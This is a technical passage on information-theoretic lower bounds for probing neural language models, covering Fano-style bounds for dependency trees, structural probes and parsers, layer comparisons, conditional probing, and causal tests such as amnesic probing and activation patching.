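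The entropy of the trees is also hard to estimate. A plug-in estimate from N sentences can't exceed log N, so reaching 10.40 nats would require at least 32,768 sentences of exactly ten words. The training portion of the Penn Treebank has only about 40,000 sentences of all lengths. Because the plug-in estimate is biased downward, the bound still holds on average, but it is even weaker.

Counting pairs of sentences with the same tree gives a better lower estimate of the entropy of T. The entropy is at least −log c, where c is the probability that two independent sentences have the same tree. A thousand ten-word sentences form 499,500 pairs. If 50 of those pairs match, c is about 0.0001 and the entropy is at least about 9.2 nats. This value still needs an allowance for sampling error, and the pairs are not independent because each sentence belongs to 999 of them. Researchers who generate sentences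 from a simple grammar know the probability of every tree, so they don't need to estimate the entropy from a sample, but their results apply only to that grammar.

### Giving credit for nearly correct trees

Under exact matching, a tree with one wrong edge counts as a complete failure. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (Duchi and Wainwright, 2013) extends Fano's inequality to cases where a guess only has to be close to the truth. Scarlett and Cevher's guide includes this approximate recovery among the main variants of the inequality.

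Let P_t be the probability that the guessed tree has more than t wrong edges. For any tree, count the trees that differ from it in at most t edges, including the tree itself. Let N_max be the largest such count and N_min the smallest. Then

H(T|T̂) ≤ h(P_t) + P_t log[(M − N_min)/N_max] + log N_max.

The proof is the same as for Fano's inequality, except that it conditions on whether the guessed tree is within t edges of the true one. If it is, at most N_max trees remain possible, and otherwise at most M − N_min do. When t = 0, N_max and N_min are both 1, and the bound reduces to Fano's inequality. Subtracting the right-hand side from H(T) gives a lower bound on I(T;R).

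Removing an edge from a ten-word tree splits it into parts with a and 10 − a words. There are a(10 − a) ways to reconnect them, one of which restores the original tree, so each edge gives a(10 − a) − 1 trees with one wrong edge. The total over all nine edges is 72 if every other word attaches to the same head and 156 if the words form a chain. Including the original tree, N_min is 73 and N_max is 157.

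Suppose the probe gets 20% of the trees exactly right, makes one mistake in 40%, two in 25% and three or more in the remaining 15%. P_1 is then 0.40. The table compares the resulting bounds, in nats, without correcting for sampling error.

| What the bound uses | All trees equally likely | Tree entropy of 10.40 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tree is exactly right | 3.18 | −4.84 |
| Whether it has at most one wrong edge | 7.35 | −0.68 |
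| How many edges are wrong (0, 1, 2, or more) | 10.07 | 2.05 |

If we allow one wrong edge, the bound for equally likely trees more than doubles. With the more realistic entropy, the bound is still vacuous, because the inequality treats all 157 neighbouring trees as equally plausible and counts an exact match the same as a tree with one wrong edge.

The last row uses a natural refinement. Instead of one yes-or-no question, the researcher asks how many edges are wrong. Call this number D, and let K_d be the largest number of trees that can differ from a guess in exactly d edges. The same proof gives

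H(T|T̂) ≤ H(D) + Σ P(D = d) log K_d.

Here K_0 is 1, K_1 is 156 and K_2 is below 8,000. For three or more mistakes, the table uses all 10^8 trees. Separating the exact matches from the near misses is enough to make the bound positive.

Duchi and Wainwright also give a simpler formula, but it requires all the trees to be equally likely. Rearranged as a bound on information, it reads

I(T;R) ≥ (1 − P_t) log(M/N_max) − log 2.

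In the example this gives 7.33 nats. A researcher who applied it to real sentences could therefore claim most of the 10.40 nats available, even though the general inequality guarantees none with the same P_1. The simpler form is unnecessary because the general one holds for any distribution of trees.

P_t is an ordinary error rate with one yes-or-no outcome per sentence. If the researcher fixes t in advance and tests independent sentences, the exact binomial limit applies. The number of test items is the number of sentences, not the much larger number of words or edges.

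### Predicting one head at a time

We can also avoid the enormous number of possible trees by splitting each tree into smaller labels. Let Y_i be the head of word i. In a ten-word sentence, each word has ten possible heads, the nine other words and a marker for the root. Hewitt and Manning's distances have no direction, so predicting heads requires a different probe. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) presents a linear probe that recovers directed trees and predicts the grammatical relation on each edge.

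The uncertainty about several things together is never more than the sum of their separate uncertainties. Therefore

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − Σ H(Y_i|R),

and Fano's inequality bounds each term in the sum. If ε is the average error rate over the ten words, the bound is

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − 10 [h(ε) + ε log 9].

Adding directions to a tree's edges can't reduce its entropy, so 10.40 nats is still a valid lower bound on H(T). With 18% of heads wrong, the bound on the information is 1.73 nats (2.5 bits), and with 10% wrong it is 4.95 nats (7.1 bits). This works better than exact matching because a wrong guess now leaves at most 9 alternatives per word.

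The test set still has to be large, because the bound adds up ten errors, each of them small. The share of wrong heads in a sentence lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it even though the heads within a sentence depend on one another. With 400 sentences and 18% of heads wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is 24%, and the bound falls below zero. With 1,600 sentences, the bound is 0.62 nats.

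Adding up the information about each head does not give a lower bound on the information about the tree, because the same information can be counted more than once. For example, an article and an adjective in front of the same noun have the same head. If that noun is equally likely to be the fourth or the fifth word, a perfect probe gives 0.69 nats for each of the two heads, but together they carry only 0.69 nats because one determines the other. The overcount can be large over a whole sentence. If the ten heads had an entropy of 1.5 nats each, the sum for a perfect probe would be 15 nats, although the tree contains only 10.40.

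Subtracting the separate uncertainties from H(T) avoids this error, but it wastes the dependence between heads. The researcher can recover some of it by predicting the heads in order and showing the probe the correct heads of all earlier words. The chain rule says that

H(T|R) = Σ H(Y_i | R, Y_1, …, Y_(i−1)).

The total log loss of such a probe is therefore at least H(T|R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a valid lower bound on I(T;R). Given the article's head, the probe can predict the adjective's head with almost no further loss, but it needs enough training data to learn such patterns.

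### From distances to probabilities

A structural probe outputs distances, so it has no log loss and the cross-entropy bound doesn't apply to it directly. The researcher first has to turn the distances into a probability for every tree. A simple way is to give a tree a higher probability the shorter its edges are:

q(T|R) = exp[−β Σ d_B(i,j)²] / Z, summed over the edges of T.

The number β controls how strongly the distribution favours short edges, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most likely tree is the minimum spanning tree, as before.

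For ten words, Z is a sum over 10^8 trees, but Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem gives the sum as a determinant, without listing the trees. Each pair of words i and j has weight w_ij = exp[−β d_B(i,j)²]. The theorem uses a matrix with −w_ij in row i and column j when i ≠ j, and the sum of word i's weights to the other words in the i-th diagonal entry. Z is the determinant of this matrix with one row and the matching column removed. For ten words, the remaining matrix is only 9 by 9, so the calculation is small.

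Three words are enough to see why β matters. Suppose the true tree joins a to b and b to c, and the probe predicts all the distances perfectly: 1, 1 and 2. The true tree has a total edge length of 2, and each of the two alternatives has a total of 3. With β = 1, the true tree gets a probability of

1/(1 + 2e^(−1)) = 0.58,

and the log loss is 0.55 nats. With β = 3, the probability is 0.91 and the loss is 0.09 nats. The distances are the same in both cases, and they do not determine which probability is appropriate. The researcher should therefore choose β on validation data, as with temperature scaling, or train B and β together to reduce the log loss.

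The bound is then H(T) minus the average log loss on test sentences. A confidence limit also requires a minimum probability for every tree. Mixing in 5% of a uniform distribution over all ten-word trees provides this and limits the loss to 21.4 nats per sentence. Hoeffding's margin for 400 sentences is then 1.31 nats, which is substantial but smaller than the 2.15 nats subtracted from the bound based on heads for the same number of sentences.

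### A parser with the same matrix

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) questioned whether probing for syntax needed its own method. They kept the distance function of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, with the same matrix B, and changed only the training loss. Their alternative is a simple parser that computes the minimum spanning tree under the current distances. The loss is the total length of the annotated tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree, so it is zero when the annotated tree is the shortest.

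The structural probe and the parser were both trained on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser got more edges right in seven of them, by 11.1 percentage points in English, but the structural probe had a better distance correlation in all nine. The results differ because the structural probe's loss requires the distances between all pairs of words to be approximately right, while the parser's loss can be low if true edges are short and all other distances are long. This gives the right tree but a poor ranking of the longer distances.

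Hall Maudslay and colleagues then converted each predicted tree back into distances by counting the edges between words. On these new distances, the parser's average correlation was only 0.0006 higher than the other method's. They tentatively recommend the share of correct edges as the measure because it is established and well understood, and argue that anyone who proposes a new measure should justify it.

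One of their reviewers objected that the parser has the tree constraint built in, so it can't show whether a probe finds trees "organically". They replied that the structural probe also learns from annotated trees, in the form of distances. This seems right about supervision, but Hewitt and Manning were testing a stricter claim, that one linear map makes the distances between all pairs of words match the tree. They accepted that a deeper probe would parse better.

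The parser gives a tighter lower bound on I(T;R) wherever it makes fewer mistakes, since both methods read the same vectors. In the ten-word example, reducing the share of wrong heads from 18% to 7% would raise the bound from 1.73 to 6.32 nats. A larger family of probes can also help. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) replaced the linear distance with nonlinear ones and recovered trees more accurately in all six languages it tested. Neither improvement changes how much information BERT's vectors contain. A distance correlation is evidence about the geometry of those vectors, but no general formula converts it into nats.

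### Sentences made of invented words

A probe can also get a tree right by relying on the meanings of words instead of grammar. In a sentence about a chef, a store and food, the meanings already suggest which words belong together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), using the structural probe and the parser described above. They trained both on normal sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced the meaningful ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Word endings and function words still show the grammar of these sentences.

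Both probes did worse on the invented words with all three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One probe's share of correct edges fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. Both probes still beat the baselines in most cases, but for BERT one probe's lead shrank by 53%.

The result suggests that much of the probes' usual success depends on what words mean. But some of the lost accuracy may have another cause, because the invented words were also new to the language models and the probes. A model may represent the grammar of these words less clearly just because they were not in its training data. If the probe were retrained on nonsense sentences, such words would no longer be new to it, but they would still be new to the language model.

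A bound measured on normal sentences remains valid for them. To find out how much information the vectors contain about the tree beyond what the meanings of the words provide, the researcher would need to estimate the uncertainty about the tree once those meanings are known, which is even harder than estimating H(T).

### Word order and sentence length

Joining each word to the next gets 48.9% of the tree edges right in Hewitt and Manning's data without using a neural network. A probe can therefore score well partly by keeping neighbouring words close together. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the structural probe and a more recent syntactic probe under a range of linguistic conditions. Both were more likely to link words that were close together in the sentence, and both had difficulty with deeply nested structures. The predictability of individual words made little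 difference.

An information bound corrects for part of this problem automatically. If most edges join neighbouring words, the trees are more predictable and H(T) is lower. A probe that always guesses a chain gives the same answer for every ten-word sentence, so its guesses carry no information about which tree a ten-word sentence has, even if half the edges are right. The share of correct edges doesn't include this correction, so it must always be compared with the chain baseline.

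Sentence length needs more care. The number of vectors in R reveals how many words the sentence has, and so does the tree. If a test set mixes sentences of different lengths, I(T;R) includes the entropy of the length, which says nothing about syntax. For lengths from 5 to 50 words, this could be as much as log 46 = 3.83 nats. The researcher should replace H(T) with H(T|L), where L is the length, and bound

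I(T;R|L) = H(T|L) − H(T|R).

The length disappears from the last term because R already determines it. She can compute a bound for each length separately and average the bounds, weighting each by the true frequency of its length. Hewitt and Manning similarly average their distance correlation within each sentence length from 5 to 50 words, then across lengths.

### Negative selectivity for dependency length and depth

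*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses control tasks, which give every word a random label to see how much a probe can memorize. The study followed two sizes of the language model Pythia through 19 training checkpoints and trained linear probes for 12 properties at each one. Two of these properties resemble what a structural probe measures. Dependency length is the direction and distance from a word to its head in the sentence, sorted into nine classes. Depth is the number of edges between the word and the root of the syntax tree, sorted into 12 classes.

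For both properties, the probes scored lower on the real labels than on the random ones at every checkpoint in both models, so selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang define it, was negative. Wang and colleagues explain that a word's identity, and therefore its random label, is easy to read from its vector, while the real length and depth depend much more on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, which means the real labels became easier to predict relative to the random ones.

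Another likely reason is that Pythia processes text from left to right. In the earlier example, the vector for "chef" cannot depend on "was", which comes later, so a probe can only guess how far away the head will be. BERT's vectors draw on both sides of a word, so this finding does not directly contradict the 2019 results. Wang and colleagues also used ordinary classifiers on single vectors, whereas a structural probe compares pairs of words.

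A probe can have negative selectivity and still give a positive information bound. Suppose the 12 depth classes have an entropy of 2.20 nats, and a probe has 50% accuracy on the real labels and 70% on the control labels, so its selectivity is −20 points. The Fano bound for the real labels is 2.20 − 0.69 − 0.5 × log 11 = 0.31 nats, which does not depend on the control accuracy. However, the negative value means that selectivity cannot be used to argue that the probe's accuracy reflects syntax. That argument would need the earlier bound on information beyond a surface feature, with the word's identity as the feature.

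## Comparing information between layers and between a hidden state and the output

Most probing studies make comparative claims, for example that a middle layer carries more information about syntax than the last one, or that a hidden state contains an answer the model fails to give. Lower bounds on the two amounts of information being compared cannot support such a claim.

Suppose the researcher in the running example tests two layers and gets guaranteed bounds of 1.20 nats for layer 10 and 1.95 for layer 20. Layer 10 may still carry all 3.91 nats in a form that its probe read badly. To claim a difference, she also needs an upper bound for layer 10. If L is a lower bound on I(Y;R₂₀) and U is an upper bound on I(Y;R₁₀), then

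I(Y;R₂₀) − I(Y;R₁₀) ≥ L − U,

and the difference is established only if L exceeds U. Both bounds have to hold at once, so they share the permitted 5% risk.

Upper bounds are hard to find. A probe's errors never provide one, and although H(Y) is an upper bound, it can't show a difference because no valid lower bound can exceed it. The design of the experiment sometimes provides a useful one. In Karim's experiment, the embedding at the answering position does not depend on the right word, so it has zero information about the word, and any positive lower bound at a later layer proves that the information increased. If a variable has few possible values, such as the single word that a model outputs, the researcher can also estimate its information directly, given enough data.

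### Layer curves

Kwanghee Choi and colleagues, in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, probed XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers. They cut recordings in six languages into single words or phonemes (speech sounds) and trained probes to recognize 76 words or 99 phonemes. The linear probe's cross-entropy bound for words rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell, while the bound for phonemes had no such peak.

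They compared the linear probe with a much larger one. At each layer, the larger probe consisted of all the later layers of XLS-R, retrained for the task, with a linear classifier on top. Its bound was higher than the linear probe's and fell steeply only near the last layer, where hardly any layers remain to retrain. A probe with 1,000 hidden units gave a bound between those two.

Choi and colleagues explain the peak by separability. If each layer depends only on the previous one, the true information cannot rise with depth, but the linear probe's bound can, because later layers may arrange the words so that a linear boundary separates them better. This explanation is convincing for the rising part of the curve. In such a chain, a lower bound at one layer also holds for every earlier layer, so the early layers carry at least as much information as the linear probe found in the middle. The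 falling part is harder to interpret. The larger probe shows that the later layers keep more information than the linear probe can find, but its bound also falls at the end, which could be because information is lost or because fewer layers are retrained.

They also propose measuring how good a representation is by the margin between two separable classes, and prove that a linear probe's estimate is off by less than e^(−d) for a margin of d. But they measure d in units of the probe's score, so multiplying the probe's weights by ten makes d ten times larger without changing the representation. We can therefore learn little about the representation from the theorem unless something limits the weights.

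The probes on XLS-R read activations averaged over time. The average at one layer does not determine the average at the next, so the information in the average can rise between layers. Suppose a sound has two frames, with values 0 then 1 if the pitch rises and 1 then 0 if it falls. The average is 0.5 either way and carries no information about the direction. If the next layer compares neighbouring frames, its average can reveal the direction completely. For two equally likely directions, the information in the average then rises from zero to 0.69 nats.

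The vector at a single position in a language model can similarly gain information from other positions through attention. The information in it can therefore genuinely increase with depth, as it did in Karim's experiment.

In exact arithmetic, the whole rise in I(Y;R) probably happens almost at once. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that in left-to-right models, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. Across billions of comparisons in six models, no two prompts had the same vector, and in the GPT-2 and Gemma-3 families the smallest distances were far above the threshold for a match in every layer. For 50 equally likely words, the curve at the answering position would then be correct but of little interest, with I(Y;R) zero at the embedding layer and 3.91 nats at every later layer.

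The curves that researchers plot mostly show how easily a given kind of probe can extract the label, which is usable information. To compare usable information between layers, the researcher should use the same family of probes at every layer and test them on the same items. She can then subtract one probe's log loss from the other's on each item and compute a confidence interval for the average difference. This is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals because items that are hard at both layers largely cancel out.

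### A hidden state against the model's output

Karim and colleagues tested whether a model has information that it fails to use in its answer. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on 800 prompts in each condition, with about 50 candidate words. With 256 tokens of filler, the model gave the right word the highest score on 25.5% of the prompts, and Fano's inequality converts this accuracy to about 0.45 nats. On prompts where the model named a wrong candidate, the last-layer probe was 73.9% accurate, which the same formula converts to 2.32 nats.

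These numbers seem to show that the state carries about five times as much information as the answer. The paper supports the comparison with an inequality that it calls a certificate:

I(Y;R) − I(Y;A) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ) − I(Y;A),

where Ŷ is the probe's guess. The inequality is correct, since it only restates that I(Y;R) is at least I(Y;Ŷ). But to show that the right-hand side is positive, one needs a lower bound on I(Y;Ŷ) and an upper bound on I(Y;A). The 0.45 nats are a lower bound on I(Y;A), so they are on the wrong side. At the same accuracy, A could in principle carry up to 3.91 nats, if the wrong answers followed a strict code.

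Counting how often each right word occurs with each answer gives a plug-in estimate for the upper bound, but this estimate is biased upward when trials are few. For a 50-by-50 table and 800 trials, the standard formula gives a bias of 49 × 49/1,600 = 1.50 nats, which is somewhat too high with so few trials per cell. If the wrong answers have no pattern, the true value is 0.45 nats and the plug-in estimate averages about 1.59, a bias of about 1.14 nats. An upper bound can safely be too high, but one this high would probably rule out a certificate.

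### What selecting the errors does

The 2.32 nats have a separate problem, which Karim and colleagues acknowledge by calling the value a proxy. They chose the right word evenly from the 50 candidates, so its entropy is log 50 over all trials, but it may be lower among the errors. For example, if the model always succeeded with 20 of the words and always failed with the other 30, the entropy among the errors would be log 30 = 3.40 nats, and a formula that starts from log 50 would be 0.51 nats too high.

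Selecting only the trials where the model errs can also create information that is absent over all trials. For example, if a model guesses between two labels by tossing a coin, and its state contains only the guess, the state carries no information about the correct label over all trials. But on the errors, the correct label is always the one the model did not choose, so a probe can read it from the state perfectly.

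Each of these prompts contains the right word and a competing word, which the filler repeats 12 times. Ruling out the competing word therefore leaves only the right one, whereas ruling out one of 50 labels would help very little. If a state encoded only which two words had occurred and which one the model favored, a linear probe could predict the other one. That rule would be right on every trial where the model chose the competing word, even if the model no longer represented which word belonged to which key. It would fail on the trials where the model was right, so the probe's accuracy on those trials would be a good check. The protocol includes this check, but the published tables cover only the model's errors.

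A valid bound for the state has to cover all trials, and the published numbers are enough to calculate one. The model's top-scoring token was wrong on 80% of the trials, and 64.1% of those errors named a wrong candidate. The probe was tested on these wrong-candidate errors, which make up 51.3% of all trials, and was right on 73.9% of them. Even if it failed on all the remaining trials, it would be right on 0.739 × 0.513 = 37.9% of all trials. The labels are equally likely over all trials, so Fano's inequality applies and gives a lower bound of 0.83 nats. The table repeats this calculation for all four conditions, without an allowance for sampling error. In the "first value" task, the prompt assigns several words to the same key and asks for the first.

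| Task and tokens of filler | Model's choice right | Probe right, among errors | Probe right, all trials (at least) | Proxy, nats | Valid bound for the state, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, 256 | 25.5% | 73.9% | 37.9% | 2.32 | 0.83 |
| Two keys, 512 | 0% | 39.0% | 37.8% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| First value, 256 | 7.4% | 35.4% | 24.8% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| First value, 512 | 0% | 12.4% | 12.3% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

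In the two-key task, the proxy falls by 1.45 nats when the filler doubles in length, but the valid bounds stay the same. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the state loses information, although it may well carry less at the longer distance.

### What the accuracy gap shows by itself

Comparing the accuracies doesn't require converting them into nats. In the two-key task with 256 tokens of filler, the probe was right on at least 37.9% of all trials, and the model's choice was right on 25.5%. The 12-point gap is too large to be sampling error. The model's last step is also linear, apart from a normalization, so a different linear readout of the same vector would have answered these prompts more accurately. However, the probe had the advantage of training on 400 prompts of exactly this kind, so it could learn to correct the model's preference for the competing word.

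A guaranteed difference in nats is also possible, because the prompts are synthetic and more of them cost little. Collecting more answers requires no further work on the probe. With the right words equally likely and the answer one of 50 candidates,

I(Y;A) ≤ 2 log 50 − H(Y,A).

The plug-in estimate of the joint entropy H(Y,A) is too low on average, which is safe here because it raises the upper bound on I(Y;A). The inequality by Antos and Kontoyiannis limits the estimate's random fluctuation, and the allowance for this is 0.10 nats with 100,000 prompts. If the wrong answers have no pattern, the upper bound on I(Y;A) is about 0.56 nats. The lower bound for the state, with its own allowance for 400 test prompts, is about 0.67 nats. The two bounds together would guarantee a difference of about 0.1 nats, far less than the 1.87 nats implied by the original figures.

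However, the difference in mutual information may not be worth certifying. If the hidden state at the last position identifies the whole prompt, it carries more information about the right word than the model's answer does whenever the answer leaves any doubt about that word. The answers of almost any model that makes mistakes leave some doubt. The accuracy gap is more informative because it reflects what a simple readout can extract.

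### What a representation adds to a baseline

Many studies compare a representation with a baseline, such as the word vectors at the network's input. The usual method is to train one probe on each and subtract their scores, which can hide what the representation adds. Suppose a label consists of two fair coin tosses, and the baseline reveals the first toss while the representation reveals the second. Each provides 0.69 nats of information about the label, so the difference is zero, even though the representation provides the information that the baseline lacks.

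Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B and R together. The second probe's improvement estimates the usable information that R adds:

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R).

In the coin example, this gives the right answer of 0.69 nats.

Earlier probes had found more syntactic information in ELMo's first contextual layer than in its second. Conditional probing reduced this gap for coarse parts of speech. The ordinary difference from the input layer was 0.14 nats (0.20 bits) at the first layer and 0.11 nats (0.16 bits) at the second, while conditional probing gave 0.15 and 0.14 nats (0.22 and 0.20 bits). About half of the apparent decline was therefore in information that the input layer already supplied. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, part-of-speech information beyond the input layer also lasted into deeper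 layers than it appeared to from the ordinary difference. The trends across layers did not change for named entities and sentiment.

Small differences between these values need caution because the estimates contain errors. With the best linear probes, the conditional value could never be below the ordinary difference, because the probe on B and R could ignore B. But for sentiment at ELMo's first layer, the conditional value was 0.17 bits and the ordinary difference was 0.18, which implies an error of about 0.01 bits. That is half of the remaining difference between the two layers for parts of speech, though the error may be larger for sentiment than for parts of speech, since sentiment has only one label per sentence.

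### A gain without new information

Conditional probing measures usable information, so a positive result does not mean that R contains anything new. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The label T records whether a model's answer was correct, and O is a number computed from the model's output, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The answer is correct with probability 0.73 if O is −1 or 1, and 0.50 if O is 0. The best linear probe on O ignores it, because the probability is the same at −1 and 1. Adding R = O² lets the probe give the exact probabilities, and its loss falls from 0.6449 to 0.6192 nats.

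The gain is 0.0257 nats even with unlimited data, although I(T;R|O) is zero because O already determines R. The subtraction is misleading because the loss of the probe on O is an upper bound on H(T|O), and showing that R adds information about T requires a lower bound.

Liang and colleagues then tested how often probes show false gains. In six vision transformers, they examined whether internal routing signals, such as the weights that set how much each layer contributes, reveal mistakes that the output does not. They kept the real outputs and routing signals but drew new correct-or-wrong labels from probabilities that depended only on the model's confidence, so the routing signals held no information about the labels beyond what the output gave. A small neural probe still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe never did.

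The cause was early stopping, which kept the version of the probe with the best validation accuracy, whereas the comparison used log loss. The baseline probe reached its best accuracy early, after an average of 18 passes through the data, when its probabilities were still poor. Its loss was 0.026 nats higher than that of the true probabilities, so the probe with routing signals, which trained for longer, seemed to benefit from those signals. In a subset of 120 tests with fixed training runs, choosing the version by log loss reduced the false gains from 50 to none. In a second implementation, random numbers in place of the routing signals produced false gains almost as often as the real signals did (80 and 83 of 120).

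The repaired comparison had the opposite problem. It missed an added signal of about 0.005 nats in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. A conditional permutation test found the signal in 11 of the 20 attempts in one setting and 10 in the other. This test repeatedly shuffles the routing signals among images, favouring assignments that are plausible given the outputs, and retrains the probe each time. It then checks whether the real assignment gives an unusually large gain. It raised a false alarm in only 59 of 3,840 tests without a signal, but its error rate is guaranteed only if the relation between outputs and routing is known exactly. The test seems better than subtracting two losses for finding out whether R adds anything, but it does not measure how much R adds.

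### Floors and ceilings

A probe score is also hard to compare across datasets, because some labels are easy to predict from superficial features and others are impossible to predict fully. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting every score with a floor, which is what a stated set of simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The distance between them is the headroom, and the result is the share of it that the probe recovers:

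(probe score − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

In one test, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. To weight the studies correctly, a model must infer how much their true effects vary, which the input doesn't state. A probe predicted the total weight the studies should receive. The floor prediction used only each study's reported sampling error. The scores are R², the share of variance explained, for data like the training data and for a shifted dataset.

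| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the transformer still recovered about the same share of the available information. The ceiling fell too, because the shifted data contained less information about the hidden variation. Conditional probing alone would also have made the representation look worse, since its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

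Floors also changed the interpretation of several well-known results on language models. In one study, probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that counted short word sequences in the same conversations reached 92% to 98%. Other results held up better. Probes for whether a statement is true transferred from statements about the sizes of numbers to Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a text-only classifier was at chance.

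Outside simulations, the floor is estimated with a trained model, and a better model of the simple inputs might raise it. Beating an estimated floor therefore doesn't prove that the representation adds anything to those inputs. In the running example, the floor and ceiling can be exact. If the prompt template reveals which half of the 50 labels is possible, the floor is 0.69 nats and the ceiling is 3.91. The guaranteed 1.95 nats are 1.26 above the floor, which is at least 39% of the 3.22 nats between floor and ceiling.

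### Information that is present and information that the network uses

None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the information. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and observing the output. Barez and colleagues distinguish two such tests. Amnesic probing removes the information and checks whether the model gets worse. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether they are enough to change the answer.

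Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model still predicted words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

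The control matters because the method can delete almost everything. For dependency labels, it removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that, for two of three properties, random deletion lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words more than targeted deletion did. The paper then used LEACE, which removes all linear information about a property by deleting only one direction per label. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94% before any removal.

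| Property | Linear probe's accuracy | Original removal | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | – | – |

A linear probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, yet removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it in earlier layers. Across their six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the damage from removal. When LEACE is used for the removal, all three of the retested properties matter for word prediction, but much less than in the original experiment. Removing dependency labels lowers prediction accuracy by 7 percentage points instead of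 87.

These methods remove only the information that a linear probe can decode. I(Y;R) may still be high afterward, and a later nonlinear layer could use the remaining information. A null result is therefore stronger evidence at the last layer, where little computation is left, than in the middle of a network.

Probes can also fail to show where the network uses information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe on the full hidden state reached its maximum score at every layer, but interventions along a single direction had by far the most effect at layer 5. The directions that a probe weights most heavily can also mislead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations behind a truth probe into many features. Deleting features chosen partly by how strongly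 they were active changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as deleting the features that best matched the probe's weights.

Karim and colleagues used activation patching to find where the right word gets lost. Each pair of prompts had the same keys and words but different filler, and the model succeeded on one prompt and failed on the other. They copied one component's output from the successful run into the failing run and measured how much of the right word's lead over the competing word returned. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, copying the attention output of layer 33 restored 18% of the lead. This is direct evidence that late attention carries the right word to the answering position.

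Copying the output of the feed-forward block in layer 35 from the successful run into the failing run had the opposite effect and lowered the score by 20%. They conclude that late feed-forward blocks corrupt the answer, but the drop means that the failing run's own output supported the right word more than the replacement did. The block may even have been partly correcting the error. Deleting its output in the failing run would test this more directly.
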